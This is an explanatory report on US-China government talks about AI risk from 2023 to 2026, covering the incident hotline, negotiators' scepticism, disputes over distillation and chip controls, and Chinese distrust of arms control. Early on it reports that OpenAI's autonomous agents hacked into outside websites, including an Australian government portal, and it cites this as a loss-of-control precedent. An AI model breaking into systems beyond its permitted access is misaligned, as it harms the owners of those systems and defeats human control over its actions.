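# US-China distrust and AI agreements: why negotiators are sceptical, and whether high stakes can change that

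## Official US-China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence, have held intermittent government talks about its dangers since November 2023. The talks have produced some short public statements, a meeting of experts in Geneva and, in September 2026, an agreement to open a regular dialogue and a direct line for reporting serious incidents. They have not limited what either country may build. Many people who have negotiated for the two governments doubt that the talks ever will, because each side expects the other to break its word. Others argue that the stakes are so much higher than in earlier negotiations that self-interest could lead the two governments to agree without trust.

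Official dialogue means talks between governments. Track II dialogue means unofficial talks between experts from the two countries, often including former officials. Participants in Track II meetings speak more freely because they cannot commit a government. Arms control means agreed limits between rivals on making, testing, holding or using a military capability. It usually depends on verification, the means by which each side checks that the other is keeping the agreement. Two governments can talk for years without coming near arms control, and the US and China have done roughly that on AI so far.

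Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. A frontier model is among the most capable of its time. Superintelligence normally means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, including in its documents on China. Loss of control is the risk that AI systems will act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. It has a small-scale precedent in the autonomous agents of the American company OpenAI, which are programs that carry out tasks online by themselves. OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that these agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

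### The American lead

The American government negotiates with a lead in chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking tools and remote computing. The best chip they allow Chinese buyers is the H200, a second-tier chip from the American designer Nvidia, and its sale requires a licence. Chinese firms have ordered few H200s while they try to build their own chips.

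The estimate of "many years" is about chips, and it came from an official who was defending those controls at the time. Bessent gave no figure for models, saying only that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The gaps in chips and models may differ in size, because a Chinese developer short of good chips at home could still rent them in data centres abroad. The US Commerce Department moved to stop this practice on 16 November 2026.

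Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that President Donald Trump's confidence that the US is ahead in AI "gives him more leeway" to approve the talks. But Chan thought an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

### From Woodside to Busan

The talks began with a summit at Woodside, California, in November 2023, where Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that government experts from both countries should meet to address the risks of advanced AI. The White House reported that the experts met six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, with Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department leading the American delegation. The Chinese delegation came from the foreign ministry, four other government bodies and the Communist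 Party's foreign affairs office. The two sides compared their approaches to AI risk, and the Americans complained of Chinese misuse of the technology. The two governments did not hold a second round.

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers what each government wanted from its choice of officials. The National Security Council and the State Department ran the American side, which the article takes as a sign that Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. It infers that the Chinese government saw the talks more as a way to support the whole relationship, much as climate talks had done.

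Biden and Xi got further in Lima in November 2024, when they agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. This was the closest result to arms control in the Biden years because it concerns the use of a weapon, but it included no verification.

The official talks on AI then lapsed for about eighteen months. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and met Xi in Busan, South Korea, that October. The White House presented the result as a trade and economic deal in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The first Chinese commitments it listed were about fentanyl ingredients, rare earths, retaliation against American chipmakers and access to China's market.

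### Beijing and Washington, May to September 2026

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, after his administration had changed its mind about the subject that spring. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practice to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He was describing a shared problem with third parties, and addressing it would not require either government to restrain itself. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) treats his remark as a significant and neglected outcome of the summit. The Chinese foreign ministry was vaguer. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), its spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments, and spoke of promoting AI's development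 and improving its governance.

The dialogue's first meeting was in New York in September, the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng were there chiefly to negotiate trade. Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent*, for the Associated Press, that the American side had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's commerce ministry then announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

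Diplomats and security officials ran the 2024 talks in Geneva, whereas in 2026 the same two men handle AI, tariffs and farm purchases. This gives AI a regular place in their frequent meetings, and both men can reach their presidents. It also ties AI to the trade relationship, where the current truce expires on 10 January 2027.

The summit ended on 25 September, and each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed about AI. Both texts appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

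| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its subject | risks and benefits related to SI | risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| Incident channel | a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

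The two versions are similar enough to suggest that officials settled the wording together, but they differ on what to call the technology. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like "super intelligence", and the White House announced that the leaders had agreed to use it. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and it kept using "artificial intelligence" itself. The name matters little, but the White House reported a Chinese agreement that the Chinese side did not confirm, and something similar happened in November over a more important matter.

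The two presidents also described the purpose of the dialogue differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. At the White House, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*. Bessent offered the most concrete list of subjects: protocols for responding to AI agents that nobody can control, and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* lists both as possible topics for later rounds. Guo welcomed the dialogue but maintained China's position that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with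 U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### The incident channel

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2026, Christopher LaRoche gave an example that illustrates the case for a direct line between the two governments. Suppose AI agents from one country get into sensitive infrastructure in the other, as OpenAI's agents got into outside websites. The second government would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether the intrusion was an accident or an attack. LaRoche found it unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately. With a direct line, the first government could at least send a warning and an explanation before the second responded.

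However, a government that had attacked on purpose would send the same explanation, so the message is useful only if the recipient believes it or can check it, for instance against the developer's records of what its agents did. A hotline requires less of the two sides than arms control does, because neither has to give up a capability, but distrust is still a problem when one of them uses it.

The published texts leave most of the design open, including the meaning of "incident". Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times whether it covers a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. Bessent's proposal in New York included a rough threshold, incidents that could affect national security, but the summit texts omitted it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain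 Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements also don't specify what happens after an alert. The government receiving it might owe a reply, an investigation, or nothing.

If the threshold for notification is vague, a government can stay silent about an embarrassing accident and later claim that it did not qualify. A precise threshold would let the other side show that a notification was due and never came, which is about the only check such a channel allows.

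There is no public sign that the line works yet. Bessent described it again in a speech on 10 November but, as VOA noted, did not indicate whether it was running. Nine days later, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* said the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" such a mechanism. The phrase is the newspaper's, not either government's, but it is much weaker than the September promise to "establish" one.

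### Shenzhen and after

In the same speech, to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, Bessent set out what the administration wanted from the next round. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two sides would exchange best practice on "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and on keeping human judgment "firmly in command" of the technology. The dialogue should also prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Pre-release testing is a promising subject for rivals because a government can describe how it tests for a danger without handing over the model. But the description can also give away sensitive knowledge. A good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, for example, shows what the tester knows about them.

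The Commerce Department announced its restrictions on Chinese use of advanced chips in overseas data centres three days before Trump and Xi met, and the Chinese government threatened countermeasures the next day. The two leaders met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Three statements about AI came out of the meeting, some better attested than others.

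Xi Jinping called on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the official Chinese account reported by Global Times (2026). His statement does not commit either government to any specific action.

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Taken at face value, this goes well beyond Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. Bessent did not explain what counts as a major operation, or whether a commander could satisfy the rule by approving a whole campaign once and leaving each strike to a machine. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. The Chinese account has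 only the general phrase about human control, so until the Chinese government confirms the understanding, the evidence for it is Bessent's description.

Trump made the third announcement himself at the White House on 20 November, saying that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". That was a marked change from leaving the technology exactly where it was. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) observed that he gave no details or date. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reported an earlier exchange in Shenzhen, where Trump told reporters that he favoured at least minimal safeguards and, when they asked what that meant, said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

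Taiwan's UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the working-level dialogue was due to meet again on 27 November, with preparations still running through the trade mechanism. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. In early December it was still unclear whether the session had taken place.

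Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit at Doral, Florida, on 14 and 15 December. Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα* reports that it would be their fourth meeting since May. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told The Straits Times that a key measure of success would be whether the agreements from the leaders' earlier meetings turn into working arrangements. On AI, the clearest test is the incident channel, which needs a definition of an incident, staff and a rule for replying before either side can use it.

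## Why former American negotiators expect little from AI talks

Before 2026 the two governments had held only one official meeting about AI, so very few Americans have negotiated with Chinese officials about it. Seth Center of the State Department co-led the American delegation at that meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. Daniel Remler, who led the department's AI policy, also attended. Chris McGuire led policy on China and AI at the National Security Council, and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had arranged the talks with his Chinese counterpart. The four disagree about what the United States should attempt now, but all warn that the Chinese government will be hard to persuade.

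### Geneva, May 2024

The American government publicly set modest aims for the Geneva talks. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) reported that, on a press call a few days earlier, officials said they wanted to exchange views on technical risks, mainly from advanced systems, and were not seeking particular deliverables. They ruled out joint research. They also said that American "technology protection policies" were "not up for negotiation", according to Martina and Hunnicutt in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. Those policies include the export controls on chips, which the Chinese government cared about a great deal.

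Each government published its own account after the talks. The White House released *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), and Geopolitechs translated the Chinese account.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra (National Security Council) and Seth Center (State Department) | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
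| Also represented | Commerce Department | Science ministry, industry and information technology ministry, state planning commission, Cyberspace Administration, Communist Party foreign affairs office |
| Points it reported making | AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy; concern over misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | AI should be people-centred and fair; the UN should lead on governance; a "stern stance" on American restrictions |

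Both governments called the discussion constructive. Keaten and Chan (2024) pointed out in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that the American spokesperson did not say what kind of misuse she meant. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the English version on the Chinese government's website, reports China's complaint about American "restrictions and repression". Neither account mentions loss of control.

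The Americans remember the meeting going worse than their official statement suggested. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that a large delegation had arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Center gave a similar account to NPR in September 2026, in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*. He called the Chinese delegates professional and courteous, but said they had "decided to play for geopolitical advantage" while the Americans took the presidents' mandate seriously.

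Chinese commentators agree that their side complained about the chip restrictions. In Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), Li Haidong of the China Foreign Affairs University says the delegates raised them because AI can benefit everyone only if relations between the two countries are stable. On that view, the restrictions were part of the problem the meeting was about, though the Americans thought that raising them changed the subject.

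Several American writers blame the failure on the choice of delegates. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, contrasts the "leading technical experts" on the American side with Chinese diplomats who complained about chips, and Brookings also calls the meeting a mismatch. This explanation is probably too simple, because the Chinese delegation, though led by a diplomat, included the country's internet regulator and the ministries for science and for information technology, all of which work on AI policy. Perhaps those bodies sent people with little technical knowledge, or perhaps the diplomat did most of the talking. In either case, the Chinese government sent relevant agencies and still chose to talk about export controls.

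The former officials also explain the Chinese dismissal of loss of control in different ways. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that developers would soon build AI as capable as a person at any intellectual task, so warnings about such systems seemed abstract to them. He added that they see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Remler doubts they were so unaware. He says Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and that leaders of China's top laboratories complain openly that they lack the compute to keep up. If Sullivan is right, better evidence of the danger could change Chinese minds. If the dismissal was a tactic, evidence alone won't help, because the officials already understood the risk and had decided that other things mattered more.

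### The agreement in Lima and the lapse that followed

The statement in Lima six months later that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons is the main evidence that the Chinese government could agree to something. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, argues that neither country can safely race ahead without engaging the other on the dangers. Yet he recalls that even the Lima statement was hard to get. Few reasonable people would want AI to decide on a nuclear launch, but with the Chinese government, Sullivan writes, "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit". Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China would openly disagree with its partner by agreeing with the United States.

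Sullivan called the result "a breaking of the seal" and told the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but he said they did not seem particularly interested. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned a week after the Geneva talks that a new Trump administration might suspend the dialogue. The Americans' complaint about Geneva may be fair, but the US government played a large part in the eighteen-month gap that followed.

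### McGuire's case for maximum pressure

McGuire has set out the sceptical case most fully, in an essay he wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. He was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia during the first Trump administration.

He begins by saying that neither country wants a terrorist group to build a biological weapon with the help of an AI model, and that in the long run they will have to cooperate to prevent it. But he thinks Chinese leaders worry much more about falling further behind the United States. He put China's lag at eight months, and he thinks they believe they can make it up. If so, they have a strong reason to refuse any limit that would stop them from catching up.

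McGuire therefore thinks the Chinese government values safety talks mainly as a route to American technology. He cites the Geneva talks, chip smuggling and the copying of American models. Geneva is weak evidence for this, because the Chinese government would have complained about export controls there whether it hoped to use the talks to get chips or simply thought the controls unjust.

He expects the Chinese government to view any cap on its AI the way Chinese strategists view arms control. He writes that prominent strategists in the Chinese military see arms control as a "struggle" through which the strongest countries keep their lead. They have also argued that Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He adds that China never had a Cuban missile crisis from which its leaders might have learned to see arms control differently. He considers the Lima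 statement a poor model for harder agreements because he can think of no other military capability for which both governments would give up AI's advantages.

McGuire concludes that an effective agreement is out of reach as long as China thinks it can catch up and does not fear American reprisals for cheating. He sees three ways to change that:

- The United States could loosen its export controls, let China catch up and hope that it keeps its word.
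- It could wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to change Chinese priorities.
- It could tighten the controls until China is so far behind that its leaders want an agreement.

McGuire recommends the last option, which he calls "maximum pressure". Chinese firms can still buy some American chips, rent others through the cloud, smuggle them through third countries or make their own with American tools. McGuire would close all these routes. Since he expects China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, he thinks this could widen the American lead to eighteen to twenty-four months. In his view, Chinese leaders would then fear American models enough to accept limits on Chinese models in exchange for modest limits on American ones. They would comply because superior American AI could catch them cheating. Meanwhile, the two governments would keep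 talking, but only about safety.

### Would a wider lead make China more willing?

McGuire says that AI models are doubling in hacking ability every four months. Taken literally, that means an eight-month lead would make American models about four times as capable at hacking as Chinese ones, and a two-year lead would make them 64 times as capable. A gap like that would alarm Chinese leaders, but it's hard to know whether they would ask for limits or put everything into catching up.

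Events in the spring of 2026 give McGuire some support. In April the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company would not release it publicly. Remler told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair". The newspaper reported that shared alarm over Mythos had led to quiet discussions of an emergency channel between the two governments. New talks therefore followed a conspicuous American lead, but it was the American government that had changed its mind about talking. McGuire himself says that the Chinese government had long wanted a dialogue, so the timing is weak evidence of how China responds to being behind.

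The nuclear comparison suggests the opposite. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, and Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, says it appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind. Kimmel thinks this is the best parallel for AI. It also fits McGuire's own description of the strategists. If they believe that strong powers use arms control to lock in an advantage, and that the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions, then an offer from a country with a two-year lead is the kind they have warned against.

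Center's account only partly fits McGuire's plan. When NPR asked him in September what had changed since Geneva, he said that China now has several capable models, which give it "a sense of confidence", that more Chinese researchers take the risks seriously, and that Chinese leaders speak somewhat more openly about safety. If these changes are connected, China may have become easier to talk to as it grew more confident, whereas maximum pressure relies on the opposite effect. But Center did not say they are connected, and he also thought China might use American worries about safety as a chance to keep selling its own models worldwide.

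The United States might also lose interest in a deal if its lead grew. McGuire's bargain requires it to accept modest limits on its own models, and it would have less reason to do so with a lead of two years than with one of eight months. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that Trump still said after the September summit that he intended to outpace China. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times in May that there was almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they see a winner-takes-all race. An even larger lead might persuade them that they had nearly won it.

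McGuire's claims about cheating are also hard to reconcile. He says that any agreement made now would be "impossible to verify", but that China would keep a later one because it feared detection. Better American AI is supposed to make the difference, but he doesn't explain how a better model would find, say, a secret training run in a Chinese data centre. If methods for finding one exist, the two governments could start building them into an agreement now. If they don't, a wider American lead would not make China's promises any easier to check.

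The United States has since tried a small part of what he proposed. The November restrictions on overseas data centres targeted one of the loopholes on his list, and Xi still met Trump three days later. This is only one episode, but together with the nuclear comparison it suggests that the Chinese government can be willing to talk despite pressure. Neither case suggests that pressure would make it accept limits.

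### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. In an April 2026 memo, the White House's science and technology office said that Chinese actors were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. According to the Los Angeles Times, the office said that the campaigns let these actors reproduce the best models' performance at a fraction of the cost, and that the actors deliberately removed the security protections in the process. The office did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the campaigns, but McGuire counts distillation as part of "an aggressive campaign" by Beijing to steal American technology.

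Whether the Chinese government is behind the copying matters for negotiations. If Chinese leaders direct it, they can order it to stop, and their failure to do so is evidence of bad faith. If companies do it on their own, the government would have to police its own industry for the benefit of American competitors. An agreement would also have to define which uses of a model's outputs count as copying. Kimmel thinks the 2015 agreement against commercial cyber theft had a similar weakness because it depended on "intent", which neither government trusted the other to judge.

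China disputes America's right to forbid distillation. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* summarises the Chinese argument that a ban would be an unfair trading practice and proof that the United States wants technological hegemony. This does not fully answer the American complaint because it does not address the removal of protections, and a copied model that will help anyone attack a hospital's computers is a danger in China too.

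Distillation is also a problem for McGuire's plan. Some American officials fear that China won't need comparable computing power if it can copy the results. In that case, tighter chip controls would widen the lead by less than he expects. The controls would probably still have some effect, because copying tends to leave the copier behind and Chinese firms would still need chips to serve their models to customers.

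The dispute has also made Americans warier of technical cooperation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that a channel on AI would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Brookings considers Chinese access to such models useful for defence against cyberattacks but too politically toxic to put on the agenda.

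### Test, press and verify

Center is less ambitious than McGuire. According to an NPR interviewer's paraphrase, he wrote in a September 2026 *New York Times* essay that, if the past is a guide, China will have little interest in anything beyond a competitive advantage. He did not expect a grand treaty to slow AI down, but he thought the two governments might still identify a few narrow national security risks on which their interests overlap.

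For those cases, he told WVIA that American negotiators should keep expectations low, have a formula to "test, press and verify" China on anything it agrees to, and remember that the United States must lead in every part of AI. He did not spell out the formula, but American officials could apply it to the incident channel. They could test the channel by sending a notice of a minor incident and seeing whether anyone replied. If nobody did, they could press the matter at the next meeting between Bessent and He Lifeng. They could verify a Chinese notice by asking for records of what the AI agents had done and comparing them with the traces left on American networks.

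Such a test can only show that the line works when there is no crisis. Kimmel points out that the Chinese military did not take the American defence secretary's call during the spy balloon incident of 2023, and fears the same would happen in a politically sensitive AI incident. If the Chinese government left a line unanswered because it didn't want to talk, better equipment and regular drills would not help.

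Current officials have similar doubts. Before the September summit, the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reported that senior administration officials doubted whether anyone could enforce or verify an agreement, and that the administration was divided over whether to negotiate with China at all.

### Talking without signing

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, would keep the talks but rule out any binding agreement. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* bases this position on two treaties under which the countries that complied lost ground to one that didn't. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships, and the powers that signed it planned their fleets around those limits. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built without restriction, which left the others with navies designed for rules that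 Japan no longer followed. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

R Street thinks AI invites both kinds of failure because it has no equivalent of naval tonnage. Counting a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, is a poor way to measure what the model can do. Sullivan similarly said on PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* that missiles and warheads are much easier to count than AI capability, but he still urged Trump and Xi to agree to talks. R Street's objection is strongest against a limit on capability itself. R Street doesn't consider limits on chips or data centres, which inspectors might be able to count.

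The two treaties also failed in different ways. Japan left the naval treaty openly, so the other powers at least knew they had to rearm, whereas the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme. The naval case supports keeping agreements short and preserving the ability to resume building, while the biological case supports refusing to sign agreements that nobody can check. Neither case rules out every agreement, though R Street is right that a mistake can do serious harm to a country that keeps its word.

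Talks could still be worth having without an agreement. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, argued that they give the United States "visibility into where China is going". The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) also recommends visibility over any package deal, so that each government knows what the other fears and is less tempted to use suspicion as an excuse for racing. But Chu also wanted to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. If Chinese officials suspect that the Americans are there for this purpose, they have a good reason to send diplomats instead of engineers.

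### The narrower programmes

McGuire wants a dialogue to lead eventually to limits on both countries' AI, but Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, in a Brookings proposal of July 2026, say it should not be a negotiation at all. Technical experts from the two governments would meet regularly to compare how they test models before release and how they reduce particular dangers, such as cyberattacks, weapons development and faults that could damage critical infrastructure. The governments would leave export controls to other talks, and the Americans would not press China to restrict its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

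They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Each government would take the precautions it thought sensible, whatever the other did. They read the Lima statement as parallel action. Biden and Xi negotiated when and how to announce that humans would control nuclear weapons, but neither made his policy depend on the other's promise.

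Parallel action needs very little trust, since a government loses nothing if the other fails to follow. However, it can only produce steps that each government would have taken anyway. A country that slows its development of frontier models alone gives its rival a chance to pass it, so slowing down makes sense only if the other side is doing the same. A dialogue of the Brookings kind would not get both governments to slow down together.

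Scott Singer of Carnegie also wants the governments to start with testing. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) proposes that they discuss how to organise red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The governments would not share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, or specialist knowledge in fields like biology that could make a model more dangerous. Singer rejects any trade of "chips for safety", in which the United States would relax its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

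Singer thinks the conversation that failed in 2024 is now possible because China has begun to invest more in AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab has its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said their results were similar to his company's. According to Concordia AI, a research group cited by the Korea Times, Chinese researchers published about 60 percent more papers a month on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025. But the group also found that only five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety test results with any release over the past year. The Chinese government could find experts for a technical meeting if it wanted to send them.

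McGuire, Brookings and Singer all want to keep chip controls out of the safety talks, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the September talks in New York left them out. Keeping them out may get harder now that the same two officials handle both AI and trade. That arrangement also weakens the American complaint about who came to Geneva. Before the Beijing summit, R Street objected that the Treasury should not be setting technical norms for AI safety, and that finance officials might be drawn to commitments that look good at a summit.

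### Kimmel's poll

Much of this scepticism comes from a handful of prominent people. In September 2026, Kimmel, now a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, tried to find out whether other experienced negotiators share it by polling seven former American officials who had taken part in official US-China dialogues under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in Track II work on AI safety. Each rated twelve possible topics for an official AI dialogue from 1 to 5, once for feasibility and once for value. Feasibility meant the chance that government talks could make meaningful progress on the topic, given the many ways US-China dialogues fail. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

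The two groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, though the Track II participants found the topics more urgent. They differed more on feasibility, with the Track II participants more optimistic on nearly every topic. The former officials put the feasibility of only two topics above 50 percent: nuclear risk, on which the governments had already reached some agreement in Lima, and using new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software.

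Kimmel rated four topics highest on feasibility and value combined: the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. Kimmel recommends a working group on one or two of these, which would begin with easy exchanges of information and move on to closer technical and political cooperation if those went well. Kimmel also recommends that the governments ask companies and scientists for advice, for example through a public call for comments like the one Washington issued for its new trade board with China. Kimmel calls the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would have the two countries pause AI training by 2029, "wide-eyed".

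The poll is far too small to show what American negotiators as a whole believe. In a group of seven, one person changing a rating from 2 to 4 moves the average by almost 0.3 on a five-point scale, which could easily move a topic across the 50 percent line. Kimmel found the former officials through personal contacts, and the Track II participants through contacts and referrals. The definition of feasibility also reminded everyone of past failures before they answered.

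It is also unclear why the groups disagree. The former officials may be more pessimistic because they know how such negotiations go wrong. But some of them served in dialogues under Obama, well before the first official talks on AI, and may be applying lessons from cyber theft or trade to AI, where the two countries' interests are different. Track II participants chose to take part in AI safety talks, so they were probably hopeful from the start. Kimmel polled no Chinese officials, and a topic is feasible only if they also consider it feasible.

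## Why Chinese officials and scholars suspect American proposals

Chinese diplomats, state media and scholars have said publicly why they distrust American offers to limit a dangerous technology, though Kimmel polled no Chinese officials. Most accept that AI is dangerous, but they doubt the American motive for raising the subject. Their reasons come mainly from nuclear arms control and the export controls on chips.

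### Limits proposed by the stronger side

The memory of the "unequal treaties" is an old source of suspicion. After losing the First Opium War, China signed the Treaty of Nanjing in 1842, which gave Hong Kong to Britain and opened five ports to British trade. Later treaties exempted foreigners from Chinese courts and stopped China from setting its own tariffs. Chinese schools teach these events as the start of a "century of humiliation", which gives Chinese officials and scholars a reason to distrust rules offered by a stronger foreign power.

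It's hard to say how much that memory matters to arms negotiators. *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025), by Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University, explains Chinese attitudes through much more recent events. Wu writes that China decided to build nuclear weapons in 1955 after American nuclear threats during the Korean War. In 1963, a year before China's first test, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to bring it into a treaty that restricted testing. Chinese leaders concluded that the nuclear powers would test as much as they needed and then write rules against testing for everyone else. China did sign a comprehensive test ban in 1996, by which time the United States had carried out 1,050 tests and China 45. Wu says the ban locked China's programme at a low technical level, especially in the reliability of its warheads and the design of new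 ones.

McGuire's report that Chinese military strategists call arms control a "struggle" can be traced to the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS, 2015) translated passages from the book and considered it much clearer than earlier editions about the Chinese military's view of arms control. *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (Hiim and Trøan, 2021) cites the book's use of the word. The two Norwegian researchers studied a decade of Chinese writing on arms control and found that many strategists saw American proposals as a trap to lock in American nuclear superiority. Hiim and Trøan thought this view too cynical but not baseless, since American officials had made few specific proposals that would suit China.

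The argument became public when the first Trump administration asked China to join nuclear talks with Russia. Trump raised the idea in April 2019 with a Chinese vice premier who was at the White House for trade talks. In January 2020, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of using China to "dodge and shift its responsibilities" for disarmament, The Japan Times (2020) reported. The newspaper also quoted Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, who said that China saw the American campaign as "purely insincere, hypocritical, and hostile".

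Zhao's own view was less one-sided. Zhao told The Diplomat (2020) that China was the only recognised nuclear power to have enlarged its arsenal over the previous three decades, and that its secrecy made the Americans worry about how far the expansion would go. In *View From Beijing* (2020), Zhao argued that bringing China into arms control would probably require confidence-building measures by the United States and more support from other countries.

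### Warheads and models

According to UCS's *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, China refuses to consider nuclear reductions until the United States and Russia have made them. The reason is that its arsenal is much smaller. Wu cites estimates that China had about 600 warheads in 2025, up from 260 in 2015, while Hiim and Trøan put the American stockpile at about 3,800 in 2021. An equal limit near China's level would require the United States to give up more than four-fifths of its warheads, and Wu reports that American strategists are discussing deploying more. An equal limit near the American level would not restrain China. If every country cut by the same percentage, China would still have about a sixth as many warheads as the United States.

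China also resists measures that wouldn't require it to give up warheads, such as notifying other countries of missile launches. Wu argues that Chinese strategists won't accept such measures until they believe enough of their missiles would survive an American first strike. A small force relies partly on secrecy to survive, and American missile defences might stop the remaining missiles.

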